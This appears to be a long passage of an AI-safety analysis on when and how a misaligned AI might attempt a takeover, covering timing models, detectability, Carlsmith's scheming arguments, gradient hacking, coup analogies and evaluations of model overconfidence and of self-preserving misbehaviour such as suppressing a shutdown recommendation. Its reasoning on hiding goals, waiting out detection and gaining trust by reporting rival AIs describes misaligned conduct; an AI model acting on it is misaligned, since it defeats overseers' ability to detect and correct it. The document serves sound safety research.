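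Slow influence differs from the other routes because nobody has to die and the power stations keep running. People hand decisions to AI because it is useful, and an AI with its own aims gradually starts making decisions that people can no longer take back. This route is open only to an AI that people want to use, and it needs their cooperation for a long time.

### Reliability and detectability

A route's reliability is separate from its detectability, the chance that people notice an attempt and recognise it as one. An adversary choosing between routes has to consider both, because it can try again after a failure that nobody notices.

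Twenty independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, provided that all the failures go unnoticed. An adversary might well prefer this to a single attempt that has a 60% chance of success but that everyone would notice if it failed. Some failures do go unnoticed, including failed attacks by human groups.

The advantage disappears quickly as detection improves. Suppose the adversary can make up to twenty tries, but loses all further chances once people notice a failure:

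| Chance that people notice each failure | Chance that the adversary eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 64% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 5% |

If people respond effectively, noticing one failure in ten is enough to roughly halve the adversary's chances, even though each try is as likely to work as before. The threshold model earlier used q for the chance that a failure draws a decisive response. Raising q often requires better detection, because people can't aim a response at something they haven't noticed, but better detection alone doesn't guarantee a higher q.

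This example depends heavily on the tries being independent. If a plan rests on a mistaken belief, repeating it twenty times produces twenty failures. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the plan is sound and each try works half the time, and a 90% chance that it can never work. A single try has a 5% chance of success, but twenty tries raise it only to about 10%. Existing AI agents show some of this pattern. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that when METR ran the same model repeatedly on the same task, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. An adversary could change its plan between tries, however, and an unnoticed failure gives it time to do so.

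Some failures are also much harder to detect than others. Thousands of deaths are hard to miss, although people may blame the wrong cause. An AI that tries to gain influence over a company's decisions and fails may leave no evidence except a rejected recommendation.

### Whether slow and lawful-looking routes dominate

The comparison so far seems to favour slow influence. It has no single moment when it could fail, its setbacks look like ordinary business, and it preserves the industry the adversary needs. A respondent in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, thought the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that it stems from rogue AI, when slow harms to society can accumulate. This single remark concerns harms that may involve no adversary, but it fits the view that the worst outcome need not begin with an attack.

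Sienicki and Sienicki describe how permanent disempowerment could happen without a disaster. People transfer important authority to AI, become less able to direct events, and eventually lose any realistic way to restore that ability. But Sienicki and Sienicki also stress that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment. People may keep the right to overrule the AI, the skills to do without it and the option of replacing it, and the adversary has to outlast or remove all of these.

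This takes time, during which people may correct the problem without ever knowing it was there. A company might change supplier, a developer might retire the model, or a new government might cancel a contract. The adversary would then have failed, though not conspicuously. If it has a 10% chance each year of losing its position in one of these ways, it has about a 35% chance of keeping it for ten years, the same figure as for the ten-step plan. Delay has other disadvantages for the adversary, such as the arrival of rivals.

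The 35% may be too low, because the adversary could lose one contract without losing everything. Rapid technological change could also make correction harder. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that advanced AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while human deliberation and institutional schedules speed up much less. A government with a four-year term would then face forty years of change before the next election. The people responsible for correction might therefore react far too late, even to an attempt that is slow by the adversary's standards.

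Slow influence may also be only preparation for a sudden move. If people would resist once they understood that they were losing control, the adversary would eventually need a way to defeat them, and its plan would then carry the risks of an open attempt. It avoids those risks only if people never object, or object only after they have lost the means to resist.

Slow routes attract less attention when they fail and do less damage to the adversary's own support, but they aren't better in general. Whether they are more likely to succeed depends on how often people change their AI systems for ordinary reasons and how difficult those systems become to change. For example, an adversary whose developer will replace it within a year would gain little from a ten-year plan.

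### The evidence for a numerical ranking

Public estimates of AI risk don't show which route is most reliable, because they usually combine several. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These figures describe different outcomes, and both include the chance that people use AI to do the damage themselves.

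Asking more experts doesn't produce a clear ranking either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three areas of AI risk that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030, and found "dispersion rather than consensus". Only 26.8% chose the most popular area, weapons and cyberattacks, and 23.5% chose the second, the concentration of power. The study also covered harms of every kind, so a high position is weak evidence of what a strategic adversary would choose.

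Some published models of catastrophe are little more than illustrations. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a diagram of a sudden loss of control, taken from a fictional scenario, and acknowledges that some readers may find the exact path unrealistic. RAND's assessment is more careful, but it covers whether extinction is possible and does not estimate how likely an attempt would be to succeed. Vermeer says his team at RAND was sceptical that numerical forecasts of extinction help policymakers.

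The claim that existing AI systems could not cause humanity to lose control has better support. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* reached this conclusion, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Today's systems would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Most of these abilities would help with all four kinds of route, so the finding doesn't show which route would become reliable first.

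Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate the probability of extinction. They suggest instead measuring how often monitors detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time to act, how often people then stop it, and how well essential services recover from a disruption. The results would apply directly only to the systems and conditions tested. But a developer that knew whether it was catching one hidden failure in ten or nine in ten would have a much better idea of how many attempts an adversary could make before it was likely to be caught.

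## Whether an adversary can afford to wait

An adversary that wants a high chance of success usually has to wait for it. Waiting helps only if, when its chances have improved, the adversary still exists, has the same goals and can still take the route it planned. A company that owns an AI can remove any of these conditions by retraining the system, replacing it or cancelling the project, even if it doesn't suspect the AI of anything.

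### What an AI could lose by waiting

An AI might hide a goal that people would find meaningless while knowing that its developer is still training it. Each round of training adjusts the AI to improve its performance and may change the goal as a side effect. Replacing one meaningless goal with another would hardly matter to people, but it would be a catastrophe for the AI, because its later self would use any power it gained for something else. The developer may also apply new safety training, or abandon the model because a competitor has overtaken it or the board has sacked the chief executive.

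The AI therefore has to compare how fast its chances of success are improving with how fast its goal and its opportunity are decaying. If they are decaying quickly, the first serious attempt could come from a much weaker system than people usually imagine, perhaps one below human level at many tasks and far above it at others. People would be more likely to survive such an attempt, and safeguards that a superintelligence would see through might still work against this system.

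Training is probably the largest of these risks while it lasts, but the AI might learn to steer its own training so that its goal survives. Researchers call this *gradient hacking*, and it seems to be very difficult. If the AI can do this before it can take over, training gives it no reason to hurry. But it may have to attempt a takeover before it is ready if that ability comes first. The AI can do much less about the risk that its project is cancelled, so even if its goal is completely safe from training, it can't wait indefinitely to raise its chance of success by the last few percentage points.

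The loss may not be total, however, because an AI may not mind giving way to a successor with similar goals, as Bostrom noted. But an AI that accepts a small change in its goals in return for greater ability may, once changed, accept another, and eventually want something the original would have fought to prevent.

An AI that is short of time also has options besides a takeover. It could make a deal of the kind Redwood Research proposes, or pursue its goals lawfully, as nearly all people with unusual goals do. If its chance of taking over is low and unlikely to grow, it may prefer either option to attempting a takeover.

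### Carlsmith's doubts about hiding

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023) defines "scheming" as performing well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith estimates about a 25% chance that standard training methods would produce a schemer, if they produced a goal-directed model that was somewhat better than humans and understood its own situation. Several of his reasons for not giving a higher estimate are doubts about whether waiting would benefit the model.

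Behaving well may not protect an AI's goal from being changed by training, though the usual story assumes that it does. Carlsmith points out that training continues to adjust the AI anyway, and that its goals may be too entangled with its abilities to stay unchanged. He also raises an objection he first heard from Katja Grace. Once an AI behaves well whatever its goal is, the content of the goal no longer affects its performance, so training doesn't hold the goal in place. An AI that wanted paperclips could drift into wanting staples without anyone, perhaps including the AI, causing the change.

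Surviving one round of training may not be enough either. Carlsmith imagines three successive models, GPT-6, GPT-7 and GPT-8, and only the last can escape. GPT-6's goal is to make a certain data structure. Even if that goal survives GPT-6's own training, GPT-6 gains nothing unless it can pass the goal on to GPT-7, and GPT-7 can pass it on to GPT-8, while people monitor them. If each handover had a 50% chance of working, GPT-8 would inherit the goal only a quarter of the time.

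GPT-8 might want the same data structure anyway, because its developer built and trained it in much the same way. Carlsmith finds this one of the most worrying possibilities, and expects GPT-6's values to be much closer to GPT-8's than to those of any given human. GPT-6 could then help GPT-8 without protecting its own goal, for example by leaving a hidden flaw in code for GPT-8 to exploit. If their goals differ, GPT-6 might still help in the hope that GPT-8 will share its power afterwards. But GPT-8 doesn't exist yet when GPT-6 has to decide, and it could accept the help and give nothing back. Yudkowsky has suggested that AIs could solve this problem by accurately predicting each other's reasoning. Carlsmith doubts that systems only somewhat more capable than humans could predict each other that well.

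An AI that relies on its successors in this way has less reason to attempt a takeover early. But it may be more willing to sabotage its developer's work now, since it doesn't much mind if training changes its own goals as a result. People may catch some of that sabotage.

Other AIs have no reason to wait. Carlsmith describes one that cares about collecting gold coins for the next six months but can't escape for at least a year. Another, at a second-tier lab, foresees a general AI uprising in a few years but expects so many other systems to compete for power that it might get nothing.

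But an AI that decides not to wait won't necessarily attempt a takeover. In Carlsmith's example, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible can make perhaps a dozen during training before people catch it, or 10^70 if it escapes and takes over. So it hides its goal, even if its chance of taking over is tiny. An AI that wants at least one paperclip does better to make the dozen now and let people retrain it. AIs that lose a lot by waiting may therefore often misbehave in petty ways but rarely attempt an early takeover. This misbehaviour would give people the early signs Garfinkel expects, so long as they take it seriously.

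### A timing model

Suppose the adversary starts with no chance of success, and its chance rises by one percentage point a month, so that after t months it is p(t) = t/100. Each month it also runs a risk h of losing the opportunity permanently. The chance that it still has the opportunity after t months is e^(−ht), so the chance that it gets to make an attempt in month t and succeeds is

p(t) · e^(−ht).

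This peaks at t = 1/h. The adversary should wait as long as another month would raise its chance of success by a larger proportion than h, the monthly risk of losing the opportunity. Going from a 20% chance to 21%, for example, is a proportional gain of 5%, which a 5% risk of losing the opportunity would roughly cancel.

| Monthly risk of losing the opportunity (h) | Best time to act | Chance of success when it acts | Chance of success at the outset |
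|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 months | 10% | 4% |
| 5% | 20 months | 20% | 7% |
| 2% | 50 months | 50% | 18% |
| 1% | 100 months | 100% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 100 months | 100% | 61% |

The adversary waits for near certainty only if h is about 1% or less, and then it must wait about eight years. In the first four rows, it has a 63% chance of losing the opportunity before it acts. So most adversaries that followed the best plan would never attempt anything, and people would never know about them.

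More generally, if the adversary's chance of success rises by r points a month and its monthly chance of losing the opportunity is h, it should act when its chance of success reaches r/h. This threshold doesn't depend on where it starts, though an adversary already above it should act at once. As a rough example, Yudkowsky expects five rivals to catch up with the leading developer within two years. If a rival's arrival would end the opportunity, and it takes two years on average, h is about 4% a month. An adversary whose chance of success rises by one point a month should then act at 24%, while one whose chance rises by five points a month should wait until success is certain. Rapid progress therefore gives an adversary more reason to wait, unless it also brings replacements and rivals proportionally sooner, which it probably would.

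The model treats losing the opportunity and failing in an attempt as equally bad, and worth nothing. Changing either assumption can greatly raise the chance of success at which the adversary acts. If losing the opportunity were still worth 30% as much as success, perhaps because a successor with similar goals might win, the adversary would act at 30% plus r/h. With h at 5%, that is 50% instead of 20%. If losing the opportunity is worth nothing but a failed attempt is as bad as success is good, it waits for 70% at the same h. Once its chances stop rising, it has no reason to wait for the extra r/h, so it acts at the static threshold, which is 30% in the first case and 50% in the second.

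The model also assumes steady progress, but an adversary's chances of success might level off, or fall as defences improve. The risk h may not be constant either. An AI that knew its retirement date would do best to wait until just before it, so the danger to a developer might be greatest in an AI's last week. Preparations could raise h by attracting attention. An impatient AI that values the future 1% less for each month of delay acts as if h were one percentage point higher. The model allows only one attempt, although an AI whose failure went unnoticed could try again. It also assumes that the adversary knows r and h. Nobody has measured either for any AI, so the table is better evidence of how much the answer depends on h than of when an attempt would come.

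### What people would see before the attempt

Suppose an AI's estimate of its chances of a successful takeover rises from zero by one percentage point a day, and it commits fully to an attempt when the estimate reaches 23%. It behaves perfectly for 22 days and attacks on day 23. Its abilities have grown gradually, but its behaviour changes overnight, and the developer has no earlier failed attempt to study.

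A very careful developer might try to provoke an attempt early. If it could make the AI overestimate its chances by five percentage points, the AI would attack on day 18, when its real chance of success was 18%. If the developer contained the attack, it would have caught a misaligned AI at somewhat less risk than without the deception. But 18% is far too high a risk to take for an experiment. Five such tests would have a 63% chance of at least one successful takeover, if their outcomes were independent. The deception would also help very little against the most patient AIs, since one that waits for an estimate of 99% would attack with a real chance of 94%.

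To use this method, the developer would need a way to read the AI's estimate, would have to know the threshold, and would have to be right that the AI uses one at all. An AI that instead tried harder as its chances improved would make weak attempts from the first day, a very poor strategy that would work to people's advantage.

A threshold of 23% is also hard to reconcile with such fast progress. In the timing model, an AI whose chance of success rose by one percentage point a day would act that early only if its risk of losing the opportunity were about 4% a day, or roughly 73% a month. If the risk were 1% a day, it would do better to wait until it was certain to win. Such fast progress is probably the worst case for anyone hoping to see a failed attempt first, because an extra month of hiding would raise the AI's chance of success by thirty points.

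### Axelrod's work on the timing of surprise

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, Axelrod (1979) analyzed a similar problem that governments face. A government can usually use resources such as double agents, cracked codes and new weapons for surprise only by risking their exposure, so it has to decide whether to risk a resource now or save it for a more important occasion. In his model, the best rule is to act once the stakes of the current event reach a threshold.

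He illustrates this with a dice game in which the player pays to stay in while waiting for a good roll. Acting on any roll earns $7 on average, and waiting for a three or higher earns $8.25, the highest average possible. Holding out for a six loses $3 on average, so extreme patience in this game is far worse than not waiting at all.

Axelrod also warns that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting their opponents when the stakes are high. An opponent that saves its best deception for such an occasion will have been quite predictable until then, which resembles the treacherous turn.

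Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, extended the model to cyber weapons, which often exploit a flaw that the target doesn't know about. Using the weapon may reveal the flaw, but the target may also find and fix it while the attacker waits. The model has four main variables:

- **Persistence (P):** the chance that the weapon will still work next year if the attacker doesn't use it now.
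- **Stealth (S):** the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker does use it now.
- **Threshold (T):** the lowest stakes at which the attacker uses it.
- **Discount rate (w):** how much a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain today, typically about 0.9.

If u is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, and G is the average gain when they do, the value of the weapon is

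V = uG / [1 − wP + uw(P − S)].

The attacker chooses the threshold that maximises V. Suppose the stakes each year are equally likely to be anything from 1 to 6, and Stealth is half of Persistence. With Persistence at 10%, the attacker should use the weapon immediately, even for stakes of 1. With Persistence at 90%, it should wait for stakes of at least 3, and with Persistence at 100%, at least 4. Stealth has the opposite effect. With Persistence fixed at 80%, raising Stealth from 10% to 80% lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1, because the attacker can then probably use the weapon again.

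The best threshold also depends on how the stakes are distributed. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, with Persistence at 80% and Stealth at 40%, the formula gives a best threshold of 8, the fourth-lowest value, instead of the third-lowest. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that an attacker should be patient when Stealth is low, Persistence is high and rare events have very large stakes. If the stakes never change, as for a criminal selling stolen card numbers, the attacker should start at once.

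A risk h of 5% a month in the timing model is equivalent to a Persistence of about 55% a year. Software flaws can last much longer. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that other people independently rediscovered only about 3% to 5% of the flaws found in two popular web browsers over three years. If a plan relied on one of these flaws, the AI's developer might replace the AI long before anyone fixed the flaw.

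The attacker in Axelrod and Iliev's model is waiting for the stakes to rise, however, while an AI seeking a takeover is mostly waiting for its chances to improve. The model fits best when the AI is waiting for a rare opening, such as a war or a serious security lapse. It suggests that the AI should use ordinary openings if failed attempts go unnoticed, but wait for an exceptional one if people would notice them. Axelrod and Iliev also argue that a growing market for undiscovered flaws makes attackers act sooner, because others are more likely to find the same flaw. Similarly, a developer that constantly searches for its own weaknesses could push an adversary to act earlier, which helps people if the adversary's odds are worse at that point.

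Axelrod and Iliev's case studies give the model mixed support. Stuxnet, a computer worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, relied on four unknown flaws, any of which someone might have fixed, and it avoided detection for 17 months. The model predicts early use for such a weapon, which is apparently what happened. But Axelrod and Iliev have to infer the attackers' expectations afterwards, which gives them enough freedom to make the model fit almost any timing. For example, China seems to use its methods too readily for the stakes involved in everyday cyber espionage, and they suggest that it may have expected those methods to have a short life or to go undetected.

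Axelrod and Iliev think their model doesn't explain China's use of its control over rare earths in 2010. China then controlled 97% of the world's exports of these materials, which electronics manufacturers need. After Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler, China abruptly stopped exporting them, and Japan released him within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so China couldn't apply the same pressure again. Axelrod and Iliev think that China could have kept this power for years and should have saved it for something more important. If they are right, a government with good reason to wait instead used a major advantage in a minor dispute.

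### Coup plotters

People who plan coups resemble a hidden adversary more closely than most attackers do. They work inside the institution they want to seize, and they risk prison or death if they fail. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counts 457 attempts by soldiers or other members of the state to remove the head of government illegally and openly, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* gives a later count of 491 attempts since 1950, about half of them successful. Attempts occurred in only about 4% of the country-years it covers, and it argues that nobody would stage a coup without some assurance of success.

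That assurance evidently falls well short of certainty. If all plotters had judged their odds correctly and waited for a 90% chance of success, at least 90% of attempts would have succeeded. Many must have either accepted much lower odds or overestimated their chances.

The risk of leaks is a good reason to accept lower odds of success. If a plot has 20 members and each has a 1% chance of giving it away in any month, the chance of exposure is about 18% a month. On the timing model, even if the chance of success rose by ten points a month, the plotters should act after about five months, when it reached 50%. Recruiting more officers would improve their chances but also make a leak more likely. By contrast, the 1962 attempt by Mamadou Dia, the prime minister of Senegal, failed because he couldn't win enough support in the army.

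Officers plotting a coup may also feel pressure to act early because another faction could move first, or the president could dismiss them before they are ready. Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) analysed the idea that such fears feed on each other. Each side becomes more likely to attack because it fears that the other is afraid enough to attack first. A president who suspects a plot and officers who suspect a purge are in that position. A developer and an AI that expects the developer to shut it down may be too.

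The success rate covers only plots that became open attempts. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments invent them to justify repression. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois also records thwarted conspiracies, which are closer to the lost opportunities in the timing model. A coup plot's chance of success from the day it begins must be lower than 50%, but nobody can say how much lower, because the best-hidden plots and the earliest failures leave no record.

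The 50% figure shouldn't be used as an estimate for AI. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for seven days, whereas an AI takeover has to last. Coup plotters can also study hundreds of earlier attempts, and they inherit a working state whose officials may obey whoever is in charge. An AI would have neither advantage. On the other hand, a single AI can plan without accomplices, which removes the main source of leaks. But its developer can inspect its work and retrain it, which a president can't do with a general. An AI can wait much longer than coup plotters if monitoring is poor and its goals are stable, but it may have less time than they do if its developer replaces its models every year.

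## Whether the first attempt would come from a careful planner

The timing model assumes that an adversary can estimate its chances and will wait for the best moment. Even if most AIs that wanted power were like that, people could still see a failed attempt early on, because it takes only one AI that misjudges its chances or has too much to lose by waiting. How likely this is depends largely on how many dangerous systems exist and how alike they are.

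### The narrow range between harmless and unbeatable

A failed takeover that shocks people requires an AI of middling ability, because a weaker one couldn't do enough harm to scare anybody and a stronger one would win. If the range between those two levels is very narrow, few AIs will be able to fail conspicuously, and those that could will probably realise it and wait until they are stronger. On this view, people are unlikely to see an AI with the abilities of a gifted politician escape, take over one small country and then lose to the rest of the world, because an AI that clever would know it couldn't hold out against everyone else.

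The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supports this by observing that damage doesn't grow in proportion to intelligence. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet, just as apes that were slightly more like humans didn't get slightly closer to the moon. AIs may therefore do nothing unmistakably alarming while they are still weak enough to be safe. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that superintelligences don't give warning shots, but they answer "maybe" to the question of whether there will be any warning shots at all, and they expect a useful one to come from a much less intelligent AI.

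How many AI systems could alarm people without being able to take over the world depends on what people find frightening. One man with a gun can terrify a city, though no human being could take over the world alone. Few systems will be able to alarm people if that requires capturing a country, but many more will if killing a few hundred people is enough, perhaps years before any of them could take over.

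The speed of progress also matters, because it determines how many models pass through the range. Suppose five developers each release a new leading model every three months, and each model has a 2% chance of misjudging its position and making a conspicuous attempt. If AI takes two years to cross the range, 40 models pass through it, and the chance of at least one such attempt is about 55%. If it takes three months, only five models pass through, and the chance falls to about 10%.

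The argument also considers only AIs that want to take over the world, and many misaligned AIs may want something much smaller. An AI employee might embezzle money, or an assistant might threaten its user. Companies would have to deal with such behaviour to sell their products, so they would probably reduce it gradually, with occasional scandals. The misaligned AIs that remained would be those patient enough to escape correction. By then people would have had plenty of warning that AIs could be treacherous, but they would have to infer the risk of a takeover from lesser offences such as embezzlement.

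Carlsmith expects fewer warning shots as systems improve, and also worries about what weaker systems learn from being corrected. If a developer penalises an AI for lying, the AI may learn to avoid only the lies people would detect, and the training may show it which lies those are. As the visible failures disappear, people may conclude that they have solved the problem, or that the failures came only from a lack of intelligence.

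An AI could hide without planning to. In an example Carlsmith quotes, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast some simulated organisms reproduced. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's rate of reproduction in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop reproducing in the test environment. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, they evolved a way to pass it some of the time. The organisms had no goals or foresight. They evolved to hide because Ofria deleted every fast one he could detect, and developers who retrain every AI they catch misbehaving could select for hiding in a similar way.

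### The Leeroy Jenkins principle

The blogger titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, argues that failed attempts are very likely if many AIs want to take over, because the first to attack will be the one that most underestimates how much preparation it needs. The title refers to a player in a video of an online game who charges at the monsters while his team is still planning and gets the whole team killed.

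Some highly intelligent AIs will plausibly have terrible judgement, since some highly intelligent people do. titotal mentions Richard Smalley, who won the Nobel Prize in chemistry and later became a creationist. An AI could be superb at mathematics and hopeless at geopolitics. It would also have to predict how people all over the world would react, without being able to rehearse the whole attempt.

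In titotal's simulation, 1,000 AIs are secretly planning to take over. Each estimates how many years it must prepare to have an 80% chance of winning. The right answer is ten years, and the estimates are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of two years. Most of the AIs are about right, but the most optimistic one usually attacks after about 3.8 years. With only ten AIs, the first attack most often comes after about 7.5 years, and it is still almost always too early.

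These results follow from the assumptions without a simulation. The table gives average times, which are slightly earlier than the most common ones, and adds a case in which the AIs make similar mistakes:

| Number of AIs | Average time of first attack | Chance that the first attack is not premature |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 years | Practically none |
| 10 | 6.9 years | 0.1% |
| 3 | 8.3 years | 12.5% |
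| 1 | 10 years | 50% |
| 1,000, with 90% of the variance in their errors shared | 8.0 years | 14% |

The last row is important because titotal treats the estimates as independent. AIs that learned about war and politics from similar text and training would probably share many of their mistakes. If 90% of the variance in their errors is shared, the first attack from a thousand AIs would come only about as early as the first from three independent ones.

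In a second version, developers release the AIs over five years. The preparation an AI needs falls from ten years for the earliest to one for the latest, and the standard deviation of their estimates falls from three years to one. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack comes after 1.7 years and is 7.6 years too early. It usually comes from an early AI that forecasts poorly, because the better forecasters are released too late to attack first.

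A careful AI can still make the first attempt. titotal tried a version spread over 50 years, in which the earliest AIs need 100 years of preparation and the latest need only one. Even a wildly optimistic early AI expects to prepare for decades, so a later, more accurate one attacks first. When titotal reduced the initial 100 years to 70, the first attack was premature again. The principle is therefore weakest when taking over is extremely difficult for early AIs and becomes easy very quickly. titotal accepts that the principle would fail if an AI went from harmless to unbeatable almost at once, but thinks this is extremely unlikely.

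A premature attack could still succeed, though. In the first simulation, the AIs aim for an 80% chance of success. If that chance grows steadily from zero over the ten years, an AI that attacks after 3.8 years has about a 30% chance of winning. With ten AIs, the typical first attack would come two and a half years early and still have a 60% chance. titotal's conclusion is much more likely to hold if the chance of winning stays close to zero until the preparations are nearly complete.

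Very cautious AIs are a problem for the principle for the same reason. An AI that waited until it was 99.999% sure of winning could considerably overrate its chances and still win. titotal doubts that every AI would be this cautious, especially since a poor plotter may expect a better AI to replace it soon. An AI that cared only about expected value might accept a one-in-a-million chance if it valued success enough and had no better prospects.

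The careful AIs would also have a strong reason to stop the reckless ones, because a failed attack could bring a crackdown on all of them. titotal thinks a secret alliance to stop them would be easy to betray and might reveal the plot. But a careful AI could report a reckless one to its developer without an alliance. This would remove a rival and gain people's trust, and the report would look the same as one from an honest AI.

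If the careful AIs don't prevent the first attack, they may have to launch their own. titotal suggests that one failure could set off several more, as other plotters realise that people are about to start looking for them. People might then see a cluster of poorly prepared attempts, including some by AIs that would otherwise have waited for years.

The principle also applies to people, though less strongly, because few of them want to rule the world. titotal imagines two groups planning to seize a small country with AI-controlled drones. One knows it needs ten years of testing, but the other overestimates the technology and attacks after a year. The attack fails, and governments respond by building defences that also ruin the first group's plan. Many more people would like to seize a company or rob a gold reserve, and AI will probably be able to help with that long before it can help anyone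 take over the world.

### Many copies of the same AI

A developer may run thousands of instances of a model at once, so even a very rare failure could happen somewhere. If 1,000 instances each have a 0.1% chance of acting early, and their behaviour is independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

But instances of the same model aren't independent. They have the same training and flaws, so if one decides to wait, the others probably will too. The rows of the table below differ only in how similar the instances are, and the average is still one early attempt per 1,000 instances.

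| How the 1,000 instances are related | Chance of at least one attempt | Average number of attempts when there are any |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63% | 1.6 |
| 100 from each of ten developers; each developer's model has a 1% chance of a flaw that makes 10% of its instances act | 10% | About 10 |
| All one model, with a 1% chance of the same flaw | 1% | 100 |
| Always act alike | 0.1% | 1,000 |

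Correlation between instances makes a warning much less likely and any attempt that does happen much larger. A hundred instances acting together would be difficult to dismiss as a malfunction, but also much more dangerous than a single one. Competition between developers makes a warning more likely because it produces AIs with different flaws. In this example, moving from one model to ten raises the chance of an early attempt from 1% to about 10%.

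Instances that wait for a 90% chance of success will still sometimes fail, but how much people learn from the failures depends on what the instances are attempting. If the goal is to take over the world, the first success ends the series of attempts, so there is a 90% chance that no failure comes before it. After a smaller success, such as an instance copying itself out of the company's computers, other attempts can still follow and fail. If 20 instances each have a 90% chance of escaping unnoticed, and they succeed or fail independently, there is an 88% chance that people catch at least one. That would be a valuable warning, although by then about 18 would have escaped.

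### Why the attempts people see would come from overconfident AIs

Suppose 1,000 AIs each have a 35% chance of a successful takeover, and each will act only if it thinks its chance is at least 80%. Their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. To act, an AI has to overestimate its chance by at least three standard deviations, which happens to about one in 740. If their errors are independent, there is still a 74% chance that at least one makes an attempt, and that attempt fails about two times in three. The other AIs, including all those that underrate their chances, stay hidden.

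An AI with an accurate view of its chances might still act if it had little to lose, but one that can safely wait is the least likely to try and fail. The attempts people see are therefore a very poor sample of the AIs that exist. An investigator who studied only the failures would conclude that misaligned AIs are foolish and easy to beat.

Existing language models are generally overconfident. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming problems before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

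In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row. The model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 if it solved a programming problem and losing $1 if it didn't. Each model could solve about half of its problems, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, the same as declining them all. GPT 4.1 learned almost nothing from its failures, and its profit stayed close to zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. All the models remained overconfident even after repeated failures.

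The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, so their poor results came mainly from overestimating their chances of success. An AI with the same weakness could reason as carefully as a strategic adversary would and still attack far too soon. However, many of the larger models were also risk-averse, and a small drop in confidence made them decline many more contracts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 improved mostly by becoming more cautious, since it got no better at telling which problems it could solve. Risk aversion could similarly offset some of an adversary's overconfidence.

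On longer programming tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT 4o, the weakest model in that experiment, became much less overconfident. An AI in the middle of a long plan might also become more overconfident and fail to abandon the plan in time.

Newer models still overestimate their chances of success. *Blind Spots* (2026) found this in all the language models it tested, small and large, on tasks that they carry out by typing commands into a computer. On the easier of two sets of tasks, predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the least overconfident model, and by 38 points for the small model Qwen3.5-9B. If errors of that size carried over to a takeover attempt, an AI that acted when it put its chance of success at 80% would have a real chance of 67% with the first error and 42% with the second.

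These results may not carry over to takeover attempts. Models have trained on many programming problems but no takeovers, so their estimates of whether a takeover would succeed could be much worse. Barkan and colleagues also had to rely on the models' stated confidence, and in the first two experiments they switched off the extended reasoning that some models use before answering. Still, Carlsmith's assumption that a power-seeking AI judges its own chances reasonably well doesn't hold for current models, even on tasks they know well.

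### Whether models hold back when people may be watching

A strategic adversary should behave better when people are likely to catch it. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested this as part of a larger study, *Propensity Inference*, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI. They put 23 language models in 11 simulated situations where a model could act against people's wishes. In one, an assistant chose which messages a chief executive should see and could suppress one that recommended discontinuing the assistant.

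One study of AI misbehaviour varied 12 features of each situation independently. Six ought to matter to a strategic AI, such as whether people would review its actions and whether misbehaving would achieve anything. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant text. Across 628,653 trials, the two groups of features explained about equal amounts of the misbehaviour, and the strategic features had no clearly greater influence on more capable models.

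The prospect of human review had only a weak and inconsistent effect on misbehaviour. By contrast, giving a model a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with people's, increased misbehaviour in 92% of the cases where the effect was large. Whether the misbehaviour would work also made little difference, which Järviniemi and colleagues take as some evidence that the models weren't strongly driven by consequences. They also point out that they described goal conflicts at length but often only hinted at whether an action would work, so the models may have missed the hints.

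Much of the misbehaviour was mild. In one situation, a user asked for an urgent email opposing a purchase, and recent Claude models often asked for clarification instead of sending it. This counted as misbehaviour, though a conscientious assistant might do the same. The models misbehaved so rarely at first that Järviniemi and colleagues had to redesign the situations to produce more misbehaviour. Some models said they thought they were in a test, and the prospect of review affected how often the Claude 4.5 models said this. A model that expects a test may behave well even when nobody in the situation is watching.

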